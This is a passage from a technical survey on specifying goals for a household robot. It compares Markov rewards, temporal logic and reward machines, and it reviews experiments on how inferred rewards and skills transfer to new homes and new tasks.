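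Regan and Boutilier use regret to decide what to ask. Their system starts with an upper and a lower bound on the reward for each action in each state. It then picks the rewards that could most affect its largest possible regret and asks yes-or-no questions about them, such as whether a reward is at least 3. They found that the system could often reach a good or even optimal policy while its bounds on many rewards were still very wide, because much of the reward function makes no difference to the best plan.

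The method in *Assisted Robust Reward Design* (2021) queries the designer by showing them a new environment. It chooses the environment expected to most reduce uncertainty about the true reward, and the designer writes a reward function for it. If Alice had seen a map with lava before deployment, she would presumably have added a penalty for lava.

Questions chosen this way still come from the system's existing hypotheses, so a system that doesn't represent dogs won't ask about one. But a person answering in ordinary language can give information that wasn't asked for. Sumers and colleagues point out that a speaker can warn about rare dangers the listener has never encountered, such as poisonous mushrooms. If the robot asks whether it may cross the rug, the owner might reply, "Yes, but not while the dog's asleep on it." The robot would have to add a new hypothesis to use that condition, because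 a planner that only reweights its existing ones could use only the "yes".

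## What each kind of objective can and cannot express

Comparing notations requires defining what it means for a notation to express a wish. In *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward*, Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) distinguish the task a person has in mind from the reward that conveys it to a learning agent, and ask which tasks a reward can convey.

- *Separating policies*: every acceptable policy scores higher than every unacceptable one. A stricter version also requires the acceptable policies to tie.
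- *Ordering policies*: the scores reproduce the person's whole ranking, including ties.

The second definition is more demanding. Subramani, Williams and colleagues (2023) chose it in *On the Expressivity of Objective-Specification Formalisms in Reinforcement Learning* because training often stops short of the best policy, and an objective that ranks only the best policy correctly may give a learner poor guidance about the others.

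### Two children and two colours

Suppose a robot hands drinks to two children, Anna and Ben, alternately, forever. Each cup is red or blue. The state records only whose turn it is, and the colour has no effect on what happens next. The owner wants both children to get the same colour but doesn't care which.

If the robot always treats each child the same way, it has four possible policies. Let a be the reward for the colour Anna gets, b the reward for the colour Ben gets, and γ the discount on future rewards. Starting with Anna, a policy is worth (a + γb) / (1 − γ²). Therefore

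V(red, red) + V(blue, blue) = V(red, blue) + V(blue, red)

because each side contains each child's red reward once and blue reward once. If both matching policies scored higher than both mismatched ones, the left side would be larger. So no Markov reward can express the wish. If red and blue earn 3 and 1 for Anna and 2 and 4 for Ben, for example, the matching policies earn 5 per round without discounting, and the mismatched ones earn 7 and 3.

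Abel and colleagues use the opposite example, in which the agent must act differently in the two states. They also describe a robot on a grid that should always move in the same direction, whichever direction that is.

With four policies, there are 15 possible sets of acceptable policies and 75 possible rankings with ties. The table shows how many of these sets and rankings each notation can express in the cup example.

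| Notation | Acceptable sets | Acceptable sets, with ties required | Rankings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Markov reward | 13 of 15 | 9 of 15 | 17 of 75 |
| Temporal logic | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 15 of 75 |
| Reward machine | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 75 of 75 |

Temporal logic is better than Markov reward at separating policies and slightly worse at ranking them. A formula can use the first two cups to pick out any set of policies, but its only values are true and false. A reward machine can use the first two cups to identify the robot's policy and then assign any reward.

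A Markov reward can express four of the sets only if the acceptable policies don't have to tie, and each of those sets contains three policies. If the owner objects only to giving both children blue cups, a penalty on every blue cup ranks that policy last. But it also ranks two red cups above one red and one blue, although the owner is indifferent between them.

Such failures also occur outside contrived cases. Abel and colleagues drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, typically with four states and three actions, and in nearly every setting some sets had no Markov reward. The share of sets that had one fell as the acceptable policies became less alike. People's wishes are not random sets, so we can infer little from these shares about household requests. But an ordinary request such as "either colour, as long as they match" has two acceptable policies with nothing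 in common.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient algorithm, based on linear programming, that designers can use to check whether a suitable reward exists for any finite environment and any listed set of acceptable policies. If such a reward exists, the algorithm finds one.

### The axioms behind a reward

*Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) examines what conditions a person's preferences must meet for a Markov reward to represent them. The preferences are over histories, or over gambles that lead to different histories. Four of the conditions are the von Neumann-Morgenstern axioms.

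- *Completeness*: the person can compare any two gambles, though they may be indifferent.
- *Transitivity*: someone who likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, likes A at least as much as C.
- *Independence*: someone who prefers A to B also prefers a coin toss between A and C to a coin toss between B and C.
- *Continuity*: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B.

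These four are enough if the reward can depend on the entire history. The axioms guarantee a utility u for each history, and the designer can pay the change in utility after every step:

r(step, history) = u(history followed by step) − u(history)

For a Markov reward, Bowling and colleagues add a fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*. It requires that putting the same step t in front of two histories multiplies the strength of the person's preference between them by a number γ(t) from 0 to 1. They prove that preferences satisfy all five axioms exactly when

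u(t followed by h) = r(t) + γ(t) × u(h)

which is a Markov reward with a discount that can vary from step to step.

The wish for matching cups breaks the fifth axiom. The owner prefers red for Ben after Anna gets red, and blue after she gets blue. Multiplying a preference by a number from 0 to 1 can weaken or remove it but can't reverse it.

Limits on risk can break independence instead. Suppose an owner wants as many chores done as possible, provided the chance of damaging the rug is at most 5%. Plan A completes six chores with no risk, and plan B completes eight with a 10% risk, so the owner prefers A. If the robot first tosses a coin and stays on its charger when the coin lands tails, A averages three chores with no risk and B averages four with a 5% risk. B is now within the limit, so the owner prefers B.

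Bowling and colleagues use a similar example to show that constrained objectives can fall outside their account of goals. People often set limits of this kind, which could be an objection to the account. But an owner who learned that the robot takes a 10% risk whenever its coin lands heads might well say that the limit was meant to apply each day. In that case the problem is applying the limit to an average, and the conflict with the axiom shows that the owner's wish was badly stated.

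### Putting the past into the state

The cup example is easy to fix by adding the colour of the last cup to the state. A Markov reward can then be 1 whenever the next cup matches that colour.

The same method works for "Water the plants, then lock the door, and stay off the rug." The designer adds three yes-or-no facts to the state: whether the robot has finished watering, touched the rug, and already locked the door. The robot gets a reward of 1 for locking the door if it has finished watering, has not touched the rug and has not already locked the door, and 0 for everything else. If it locks the door before it finishes watering, the third fact becomes "yes" and the robot can no longer earn the reward. This reward is Markov, and it is even a weighted sum of features, with the single feature "locks the door correctly".

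So whether a Markov reward can express order depends on what the state contains. Adding the three facts to the state multiplies the number of states by up to eight. The four-state reward machine for the same sentence multiplies it by only four, because it merges all the ways of failing.

Before the owner speaks, the designer has to know which facts to record. Recording everything would avoid that choice, but if ten things can happen at each step, there are 10²⁰ possible histories after twenty steps. The robot would almost never see the same history twice, and would have to learn what to do in each.

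### Reward machines and temporal logic

Subramani and colleagues compared 17 notations in pairs to see whether, in every finite environment, one could express every ordering of policies that the other could. They included policies that choose at random, and scored a formula in linear temporal logic (LTL) by the probability that a policy satisfies it. They found that reward machines and LTL can each express orderings that the other cannot.

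A single LTL formula cannot strictly rank three outcomes. Suppose a robot can serve tea, coffee or water, and its owner prefers them in that order. A Markov reward of 1 for tea, 0 for coffee and −1 for water expresses this ranking. A reward machine can express it too, because a reward machine with a single state is just a Markov reward. But an LTL formula is either true or false of a policy that always serves the same drink, so at least two of the three such policies must tie.

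Subramani and colleagues illustrate the other direction with the objective of never entering a certain state. Suppose a robot stands at the top of some stairs. At each time step it either stays put or, with a fixed probability, falls and can't get back up. The table compares the formula G ¬fallen with a reward of −1 for every time step at the bottom, discounted by 0.99 per time step.

| Chance of falling at each step | Probability that the formula is true | Discounted reward |
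|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0 | −49.7 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0 | −0.98 |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | 0 | −0.01 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 |

Over an infinite run, any fixed risk eventually leads to a fall, so all three careless robots are equally bad under the formula. No reward machine can reproduce this ordering, because its rewards are bounded and the distant future counts for little, so a tiny change in the policy can change the score only slightly. If all the careless robots had the same score, the careful one would have to have that score too.

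The same argument applies to "check the plants again and again, forever", or G F check. A robot that checks with any fixed probability above zero at each step, even one in a million, will check infinitely often, so it satisfies the formula as fully as one that checks at every step. No reward machine can give all of these robots the same score while giving a lower score to a robot that never checks. But few owners would want all of these robots to score the same. For both wishes, the discounted reward is probably closer to what people mean, even though the formula looks like the literal translation.

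The discounted reward in the table fails only under the ordering definition. It ranks the careful robot above every careless one, so it separates the acceptable policy from the others.

### Why some sources rank reward machines lower

Shao (2025), in *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees*, considers reward machines less expressive than LTL because they can't express conditions on infinite sequences. According to Shao, reward machines are equivalent to regular expressions, a standard notation for patterns in finite sequences.

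This does not contradict the results of Subramani and colleagues, who made a different comparison. The comparison here covers only which runs a notation can classify as successes, so a reward machine's ability to rank three drinks does not count in its favour. "Again and again, forever" clearly favours LTL, because no finite part of a run can show whether the robot will keep checking.

On finite records, however, the ranking is the other way round. Suppose the owner says, "Water the fern every second day, starting today", and doesn't mind extra waterings in between. A natural attempt at a formula, with one step per day, is

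watered ∧ G(watered → X X watered)

But if the robot also waters the fern tomorrow, this formula requires it to water every second day from then on too, which means watering every day. By a standard result in logic, no LTL formula using only "watered" can express the rule. A reward machine can express it with two states, "due" and "not due", that alternate daily, and a penalty for not watering on a day when it is due. Regular expressions can describe every set of finite records that LTL can, and also some that require this kind of counting. Since most household tasks end, this advantage may matter more for a robot than LTL's advantage on infinite runs.

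### Three other ways to score a policy

Three more of the 17 notations can each express something that reward machines, LTL and the other two cannot. *Limit-average reward* is the average reward per step in the long run. An *outer nonlinear* reward applies a function, such as a threshold, to a policy's expected total reward. *Regularised* reward adds a bonus or penalty that depends on the policy's probabilities of choosing each action. For each of the five, the table gives one wish it can't express, based on the proofs by Subramani and colleagues.

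| Notation | A wish it can't express |
|---|---|
| Reward machine | Never fall, with every fixed risk of falling equally bad |
| LTL | Tea over coffee over water |
| Limit-average reward | Take the scenic route to the charger, then stay there |
| Outer nonlinear reward | Sooner or later, use all three of the available actions |
| Regularised reward | Give both children the same colour |

Limit-average reward can't express a preference for a scenic route over another because the two routes differ for only a few steps, which have no effect on an average over an infinite run.

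A goal program that scores a whole trajectory, or record of behaviour, is one kind of function from trajectories to numbers. In principle, such functions can express everything that reward machines, LTL and limit-average reward can. But a policy's score is still an average over the trajectories it might produce, so it can't capture some preferences about probabilities. Suppose a robot will hang a key on one of two hooks, and the owner likes either hook but doesn't want the robot to choose at random. If both trajectories score 5, a random choice also averages 5, so the score doesn't reflect the owner's objection. A regularised reward can do so by subtracting a penalty for randomness.

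These results cover only policies that depend on the current state alone. When Subramani and colleagues considered policies with memory, all their proofs that one notation can't express another still held. However, some notations near the top of the hierarchy could no longer express everything that reward machines can. This matters for any instruction with "then" in it, because a robot often has to remember what it has done to follow it.

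### Abel and Ho's comparison

Abel and Ho list eleven goal languages in a table, with the computational methods each supports and its expressive power relative to Markov reward. The table is a useful overview, but several entries need qualification.

| Goal language | Expressive power, according to Abel and Ho | Qualification |
|---|---|---|
| Average reward | More than Markov reward | It can also express less, since it ignores early differences. |
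| Temporal logic | More than Markov reward, including time and regular expressions | The entry cites work on reward machines and fits them better. LTL can't rank three drinks or express the fern rule. |
| First-order logic | The same as Markov reward | A goal that is only true or false can't weigh price against distance. |
| Constrained reward | More than Markov reward | None needed: without the constraint, it is an ordinary reward. |
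| Reward programs | More than Markov reward | This depends on the operators and vocabulary of the programming language. |

Most of these problems disappear if "more than Markov reward" means only that a language can express some things a Markov reward can't. It doesn't imply that the language can also express everything a Markov reward can.

Abel and Ho also overstate the 2021 theorem, as if every finite environment had a set of acceptable policies that no Markov reward can express. The original theorem is only that some environments have such a set. In an environment with one state and two actions, for example, every set has a Markov reward that expresses it.

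### The price of a larger space

The most expressive notations are usually the hardest to optimise. Markov rewards work with dynamic programming, which calculates a state's value from the values of the states that can follow it. One of the most expressive notations in the comparison by Subramani and colleagues may need a separate reward function for every possible transition, which comes to a million functions for 500 states and four actions (500 × 4 × 500). The team suspects, but did not test, that no notation at the top of its hierarchy is practical to optimise in general. LTL is less extreme, but Shao reports that earlier LTL learning methods with guarantees needed too much experience to be practical, and proposes a more efficient one.

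Larger spaces also make it harder to identify what someone wants. With five children instead of two, the robot has 32 policies, and there are more than four billion possible sets of acceptable ones. Suppose the robot starts out treating every set as equally likely and then learns whether 31 of the policies are acceptable. If at least one of those 31 is acceptable, the last policy still has a 50% chance of being acceptable. A space that contains every possible set gives the robot no basis for generalising, so the prior has to provide one, for example by favouring simple rules such as "all the same colour". The robot then has to search for those rules, which can take a lot of computation in a space of programs.

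If the robot assumes a Markov reward, five comparisons are enough to find the best policy. It starts with red cups for everyone and asks, for each child in turn, whether switching that child to blue would be better or worse. An owner who wants all the cups to match will answer "worse" every time. The robot correctly concludes that giving everyone red is acceptable, but it also concludes that giving everyone blue is the worst policy, although the owner would be just as happy with it.

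## Carrying an inferred objective to a new environment

At home there are always enough red cups, so the robot's mistaken ranking does no harm. The robot gives all five children red cups, and the owner is content. The mistake first shows when the family takes the robot to a holiday house with four red cups and plenty of blue ones. There the robot serves four red cups and one blue, which is the best available choice under the objective it inferred, but the owner would want five blue.

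A new environment can differ from the old one in three ways. In a *new layout*, the task is the same but some things, such as the plants, are in different places. With *new objects or features*, the home contains something the objective doesn't cover, such as a bath mat or a dog. With a *changed task*, the owner wants something else, such as locking the door before watering the plants.

An inferred objective should still apply in a new layout, since it doesn't depend on where things are. But its meaning stays the same only if each of its parts means the same thing in the new environment.

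| Objective | What must stay fixed | How a new home can break it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights on features | What each feature measures, and in what units | A robot with shorter steps counts more steps on the same rug |
| Temporal-logic formula | The labelling function | The function labels a bath mat as a rug |
| Reward machine | The labelling function, and the balance between rewards for progress and for finishing | A small reward per opened door outweighs the final reward in a house with many doors |
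| List of goals | The objects in the goals, and the range of things people want | The new family has a cat to feed, which no listed goal covers |
| Goal program | The meaning of its primitives and object categories | A game needs a hexagonal bin, and the room has a round one |

In the earlier household example, each step on the rug had a weight of −2, and watering the second plant was worth one such step. A robot with steps half as long needs two steps to cross the same stretch. That lowers the score for watering both plants from 8 to 6, below the 7 for watering only one, so this robot doesn't water the second plant, even though the owner's wishes are the same.

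For formulas and reward machines, the weak point is usually the labelling function. In *Beyond Fixed Tasks* (2025), this function takes the agent's observations as input, so a new camera can change what a reward machine rewards even if the machine's transitions stay the same.

Most tests so far have changed only the layout or the options. The flight and mushroom experiments scored inferred weights on new choices with the same features, and Lang2LTL had a map database for each new city. ARM-FM's one example of an unseen task is closer to a change of task than a change of environment.

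### Learning a reward or copying a policy

Psychologists can test whether an animal is pursuing a goal or following a habit. In a version that Abel and Ho describe, experimenters move the water in a maze that a rat has learned. If the rat soon stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it was pursuing a goal. A robot that has only copied a route has something like a habit.

*From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara et al., 2019) compares learning a reward with learning a policy for instructions such as "go to the fruit bowl". The reward could be little more than a fruit-bowl detector, which works in any house, while a policy has to produce a different route in each one.

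The experiments used 1,413 tasks in 76 simulated house layouts. In about half, the agent had to follow a navigation command, such as "go to the cup", and in the rest it had to move an object somewhere. A fixed grammar generated the commands. The agent received four small images, one for each direction, with every pixel labelled by object, so it didn't have to recognise a cup from its appearance.

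For each training task, the system had the command L and ten optimal demonstrations. It trained a neural network to output a reward from the observation o, the action a and the command, using the update

change in θ ∝ Σ [ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_θ(s, a)] × ∇r_θ(o(s), a, L)

Here ρ_demo measures how often the demonstrations take action a in state s, and ρ_θ measures how often the best policy for the current reward does. If the demonstrator reaches the cup more often than that policy does, the reward for views of the cup goes up. Computing ρ_θ requires a full map of the house, but evaluating the trained reward doesn't.

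Fu and colleagues tested the learned reward on 236 tasks in familiar houses, each a new combination of familiar objects and places, and on 173 tasks in new houses. They used an exact planner to find the best policy for that reward, and compared it with a network trained to copy the optimal actions directly.

| Method | Training tasks | New tasks, familiar houses | New houses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward learned from demonstrations | 66.9% | 51.9% | 36.4% |
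| Copied policy | 40.3% | 19.6% | 8.5% |
| Reward network trained on the true reward values | 86.1% | 74.1% | 65.7% |

In new houses, the learned reward kept 54% of its training success and the copied policy only 21%. But the copied policy was already poor on the training tasks, so transfer explains only part of the gap. The comparison also favours the reward, because the planner knew the layout of each new house, whereas the copied policy relied on its observations. Knowing the layout let the planner work out a new route in each house, which is why the reward carried over better. A robot that can't map a house or practise in it would lose much of that advantage.

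When the researchers replaced the exact planner with DQN, a standard algorithm that learns by trial and error, success in new houses fell from 36.4% to 8.0%, about the same as for the copied policy. Even with the network trained on true rewards, success fell from 65.7% to 9.2%. Adding rewards for progress, computed from the exact solution, raised success to 57.5% with that network but only to 14.9% with the reward learned from demonstrations. Small random variations in the learned reward don't matter to a planner that takes into account the large reward at the goal, but they can mislead an agent that has never reached it.

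Some failures did come from the objective. A common error was to reward the agent for carrying an object, such as a vase, to the right place even if it never put the object down. Some commands were also ambiguous, as when a house had two beds. All the objects were familiar, so the experiment didn't test whether the reward would work for a new kind of object.

Zhou and Small (2020), in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Goals*, later learned a reward and a policy together. To help both generalise, they trained a model to generate new goal descriptions for recorded trajectories. Their method clearly beat the alternatives on a visual navigation benchmark.

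### One penalty in two hallways

Even if every feature keeps its meaning, reward numbers that work in one environment can fail in another. Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017), in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, give an example that fits the household robot. Suppose the robot has to reach its charger without touching the rug, and it can take either of two routes, each two steps long if nothing goes wrong. One route crosses the rug for one step. The other runs along a polished floor, where the robot slides onto the rug with probability p and gets stuck there forever.

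The designer gives a reward of 1 for reaching the charger and −1 for each step on the rug, with a discount of 0.8. The shortcut is worth −1 + 0.8 = −0.2. The polished floor is worth 0.8 × (1 − p) − 5p, where the 5 is the discounted total of a penalty of 1 at every step forever (1 + 0.8 + 0.64 + … = 5). The last two columns give the probability of satisfying the formula ¬rug U charger.

| Chance of sliding | Reward, shortcut | Reward, polished floor | Formula, shortcut | Formula, polished floor |
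|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −0.20 | 0.22 | 0 | 0.9 |
| 0.3 | −0.20 | −0.94 | 0 | 0.7 |

The polished floor gives the robot a better chance of staying off the rug in both hallways, but a robot following the reward crosses the rug in the second. A larger penalty doesn't change this. With a penalty of size r, the polished floor scores higher only if r × (1 − 5p) > 0.8p. At p = 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 is enough. Once p reaches 0.2, the left side is zero or negative, so no penalty is large enough.

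The robot makes this mistake because the reward counts its steps on the rug, while the owner cares whether it steps there at all. If the first contact ended the task, the shortcut would be worth −1 and the polished floor 0.26 at p = 0.3, and the polished floor would have the higher value for every p below 1. The reward machine for the household instruction already works this way, since touching the rug leads to its Failed state.

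Littman and colleagues prefer to start from a formula, but ordinary LTL is difficult to use with a robot that learns from experience. If a robot at the top of the stairs has even a tiny fixed risk of falling at each time step, the probability that it never falls drops from 1 to 0, and no fixed number of trials can reliably distinguish a tiny risk from none.

Their solution, *geometric LTL* (GLTL), lets each temporal operator expire with a fixed probability at every step. "Always p" then means that p holds until the operator expires, and "eventually p" means that p becomes true before then. If the operator expires with probability e per step and the robot falls with probability q, it satisfies "never fall" with probability roughly e / (e + q). With e = 0.1, the probability is 0.91 for a robot that falls once in 100 steps and 0.99999 for one that falls once in a million. A small error in estimating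 q now changes this probability only slightly.

The drawback is that "always" only has to hold until the operator expires, so a robot that falls just afterwards has still satisfied the formula. GLTL also favours fast routes, so distance matters. In the following invented example, the operator expires with probability 0.001 per step, and the robot can take a long safe route or a short one with a 20% chance of touching the rug.

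| House | Steps, safe / risky | LTL, safe / risky | GLTL, safe / risky |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 50 / 10 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.95 / 0.79 |
| Six times as large | 300 / 60 | 1.00 / 0.80 | 0.74 / 0.75 |

In the larger house, GLTL narrowly prefers the risky route. A designer would have to choose a slower expiry rate for large houses, so the specification isn't fully independent of the environment. GLTL still removes the problem with the polished floor, where both routes have the same length.

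Littman and colleagues illustrate GLTL by applying one formula in two small grids. The formula requires the agent to reach red without touching blue, then go to green. In one grid, blue cells form a partial wall between red and green. The agent walks around the wall to reach red and then straight through it to green, because the ban on blue ends once it reaches red. Both grids are worked examples with known dynamics and do not test learning.

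### Reusing skills when the task changes

If the owner changes the task, the old objective no longer applies, but the robot may still be able to use what it learned from the old task. *LTL-Transfer* (Liu, Shah and colleagues, 2022) reuses learned skills in four steps.

1. The agent learns policies for a set of training formulas, each of which the system has converted into a reward machine.
2. The system cuts these policies into skills. It records which conditions each skill maintains while it runs, which condition it achieves at the end, and how likely it is to succeed from each position.
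3. For a new formula, the system builds another reward machine and removes every transition that no skill can make safely.
4. The agent follows a remaining path to success, using the most promising skill at each stage. If it runs out of suitable skills, it stops.

Suppose the agent has learned only to fetch an axe and to fetch wood. It can combine these skills to "get an axe, then wood" if the formula allows it to pass over wood on the way to the axe. If the new formula forbids touching wood before the axe, the agent does not start, because using its axe skill might take it across a square with wood on it.

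After training on 50 formulas in a Minecraft-like grid, the agent completed over 90% of 500 new ones and never broke a constraint. It almost always succeeded when the formula set no order or only required a visit to one place after a visit to another. It succeeded less often when the formula banned visiting one place before another. A neural method trained on the same formulas broke constraints about as often as an agent that moved at random.

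The researchers also used two delivery tasks for training in simulation, then gave a four-legged robot ten new ones. It completed eight and correctly refused the other two, for which it had no safe combination of skills. The map didn't change between training and testing, so the robot was tested on new tasks but not in new homes.

Combining skills can also produce inefficient behaviour. Abel and Ho describe a rat that has learned one path to a big cheese and a small blue one, and another path to the same big cheese and a small pink one. Averaging the two paths might take the rat straight to the big cheese and miss both small ones. To get all three, it has to combine the goals before planning. LTL-Transfer runs its skills one after another instead of averaging them, but it can still choose a longer route than necessary. Liu and colleagues leave finding the best route to future work.

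### Unseen formulas in unfamiliar layouts

Newer methods handle changed tasks and new layouts together. *One Subgoal at a Time* (Guo, Işık and colleagues, 2025) presents GenZ-LTL, which breaks a formula into subgoals, each with something to reach and a set of things to avoid. The only information the policy gets about the zones is its distances to the current target and to the nearest things it should avoid. A policy that has learned to reach green while avoiding blue can therefore reach blue while avoiding green. This requires sensors that respond to every colour in the same way. A robot with only a "blue" sensor can't learn to reach green zones in random positions.

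In *SpecRLBench*, the same team (Guo, İşik and colleagues, 2026) later compared five methods on a shared benchmark. The letters or coloured zones appear in random positions in each episode. The table gives success rates on tasks with an end, for formulas like those in training and for unseen, more complex ones.

| Method | Letters, familiar formulas | Letters, unseen | Zones, familiar formulas | Zones, unseen |
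|---|---|---|---|---|
| GenZ-LTL | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.98 | 0.96 |
| RAD-embeddings | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.92 | 0.69 |
| DeepLTL | 0.83 | 0.70 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| GCRL-LTL | 0.76 | 0.66 | 0.85 | 0.63 |
| LTL2Action | 0.59 | 0.01 | 0.58 | 0.04 |

LTL2Action encodes the whole remaining formula with a neural network, so an unfamiliar formula gives its policy an unfamiliar input. GenZ-LTL reduces every formula to subgoals like those it has practised and treats the things to avoid as strict constraints. On tasks that never end, a single robot using GenZ-LTL broke a safety rule in at most 5% of runs, while the worst rates for DeepLTL and GCRL-LTL were 37% and 56%.

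An agent that works on one subgoal at a time can make later ones impossible. *Zero-Shot Instruction Following in RL via Structured LTL Representations* (Jackermeier, Giuri and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of an agent that enters a room to achieve its first subgoal and gets locked in, so it cannot achieve the second. The paper's policy takes later subgoals into account. Such traps seem unlikely in the benchmark's environments of letters and coloured zones, so the results may make GenZ-LTL look better than it is.

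Zhang, Zhou and Kan (2026), in *Temporal Logic Guided Universal Task Representations for Reinforcement Learning*, keep a network that encodes the formula but train it directly on reward, not through the policy's errors. On unseen manipulation tasks, they report success rates 15% to 45% higher than with earlier methods.

A reward can also carry over to a different robot. *Causal Reward World Models* (2026) describes a model of how reward-related variables affect one another, built from 20 tasks for a robot hand with many joints. The model then produced rewards for single-arm robots in another simulator without trial runs there. The success rate was 64% for picking up a cube, 89% for opening a cabinet door and 80% for turning a tap. But the researchers chose tasks whose reward variables the model already contained, so the result doesn't extend to new features. Guo and colleagues likewise list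 propositions absent from training as an unsolved problem for methods that use LTL.

### Finding out which part failed

If a robot in a new home drives onto a bath mat, the cause may be its objective, its perception or its policy. The inferred rule may cover only rugs, although the owner objects to wet mats. The rule may cover mats, but the camera misses this one. Or the rule and the perception may both be correct, and the robot steers badly. Experimenters can separate these causes by replacing one component at a time with a correct one.

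Pannacci, Fanti and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding LTL Tasks in Sub-Symbolic RL Environments for Zero-Shot Generalization*, did this for perception. Their agent gets images and a formula but no labels linking the two. It replays its experience through the formula's reward machine and adjusts its labelling function until the machine predicts the rewards the agent received. This is another identifiability problem, because several labellings can explain the same rewards. Training on many formulas gave the agent enough evidence to learn accurate labels.

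They then repeated the tests with the true labelling function. The scores below are average returns, where a success counts as 1, a violation as −1 and anything else as 0.

| Test | Learned labels | True labels |
|---|---|---|
| Grid world, avoidance, familiar kinds of formula | 0.990 | 0.992 |
| Grid world, avoidance, longer sequences | 0.767 | 0.745 |
| Continuous world, more sequences at once | 0.930 | 0.983 |
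| Continuous world, avoidance, familiar kinds of formula | −0.008 | 0.002 |

In the grid world, longer sequences lowered the score just as much with true labels, so the policy caused the drop. With more sequences in the continuous world, correct labels raised the score by about 0.05, which is the amount lost to imperfect perception. The learned labels in the last row were over 95% accurate, and the agent failed even with perfect ones, though someone who saw only the first column might have blamed perception.

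Fu and colleagues made the corresponding change to the policy by comparing exact planning with DQN. The reward was the same for both, so the drop in success came from the policy. LTL-Transfer logs the reason for each failure, and most failures came from a lack of suitable skills. SpecRLBench supplies the correct formula and labels, so its failures come from the policy or from how a method represents the formula.

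These experiments with formulas can't detect a wrong objective because they define success as satisfying the formula. Detecting one requires a separate standard of success. In Fu and colleagues' work, the simulator provided that standard by checking whether the vase was in its place, regardless of the learned reward. In a real home, the standard is the owner's judgement. In the holiday house, the robot identifies every cup correctly and serves them exactly as its inferred reward requires, so if the owner still objects to the one blue cup, the objective must be wrong.
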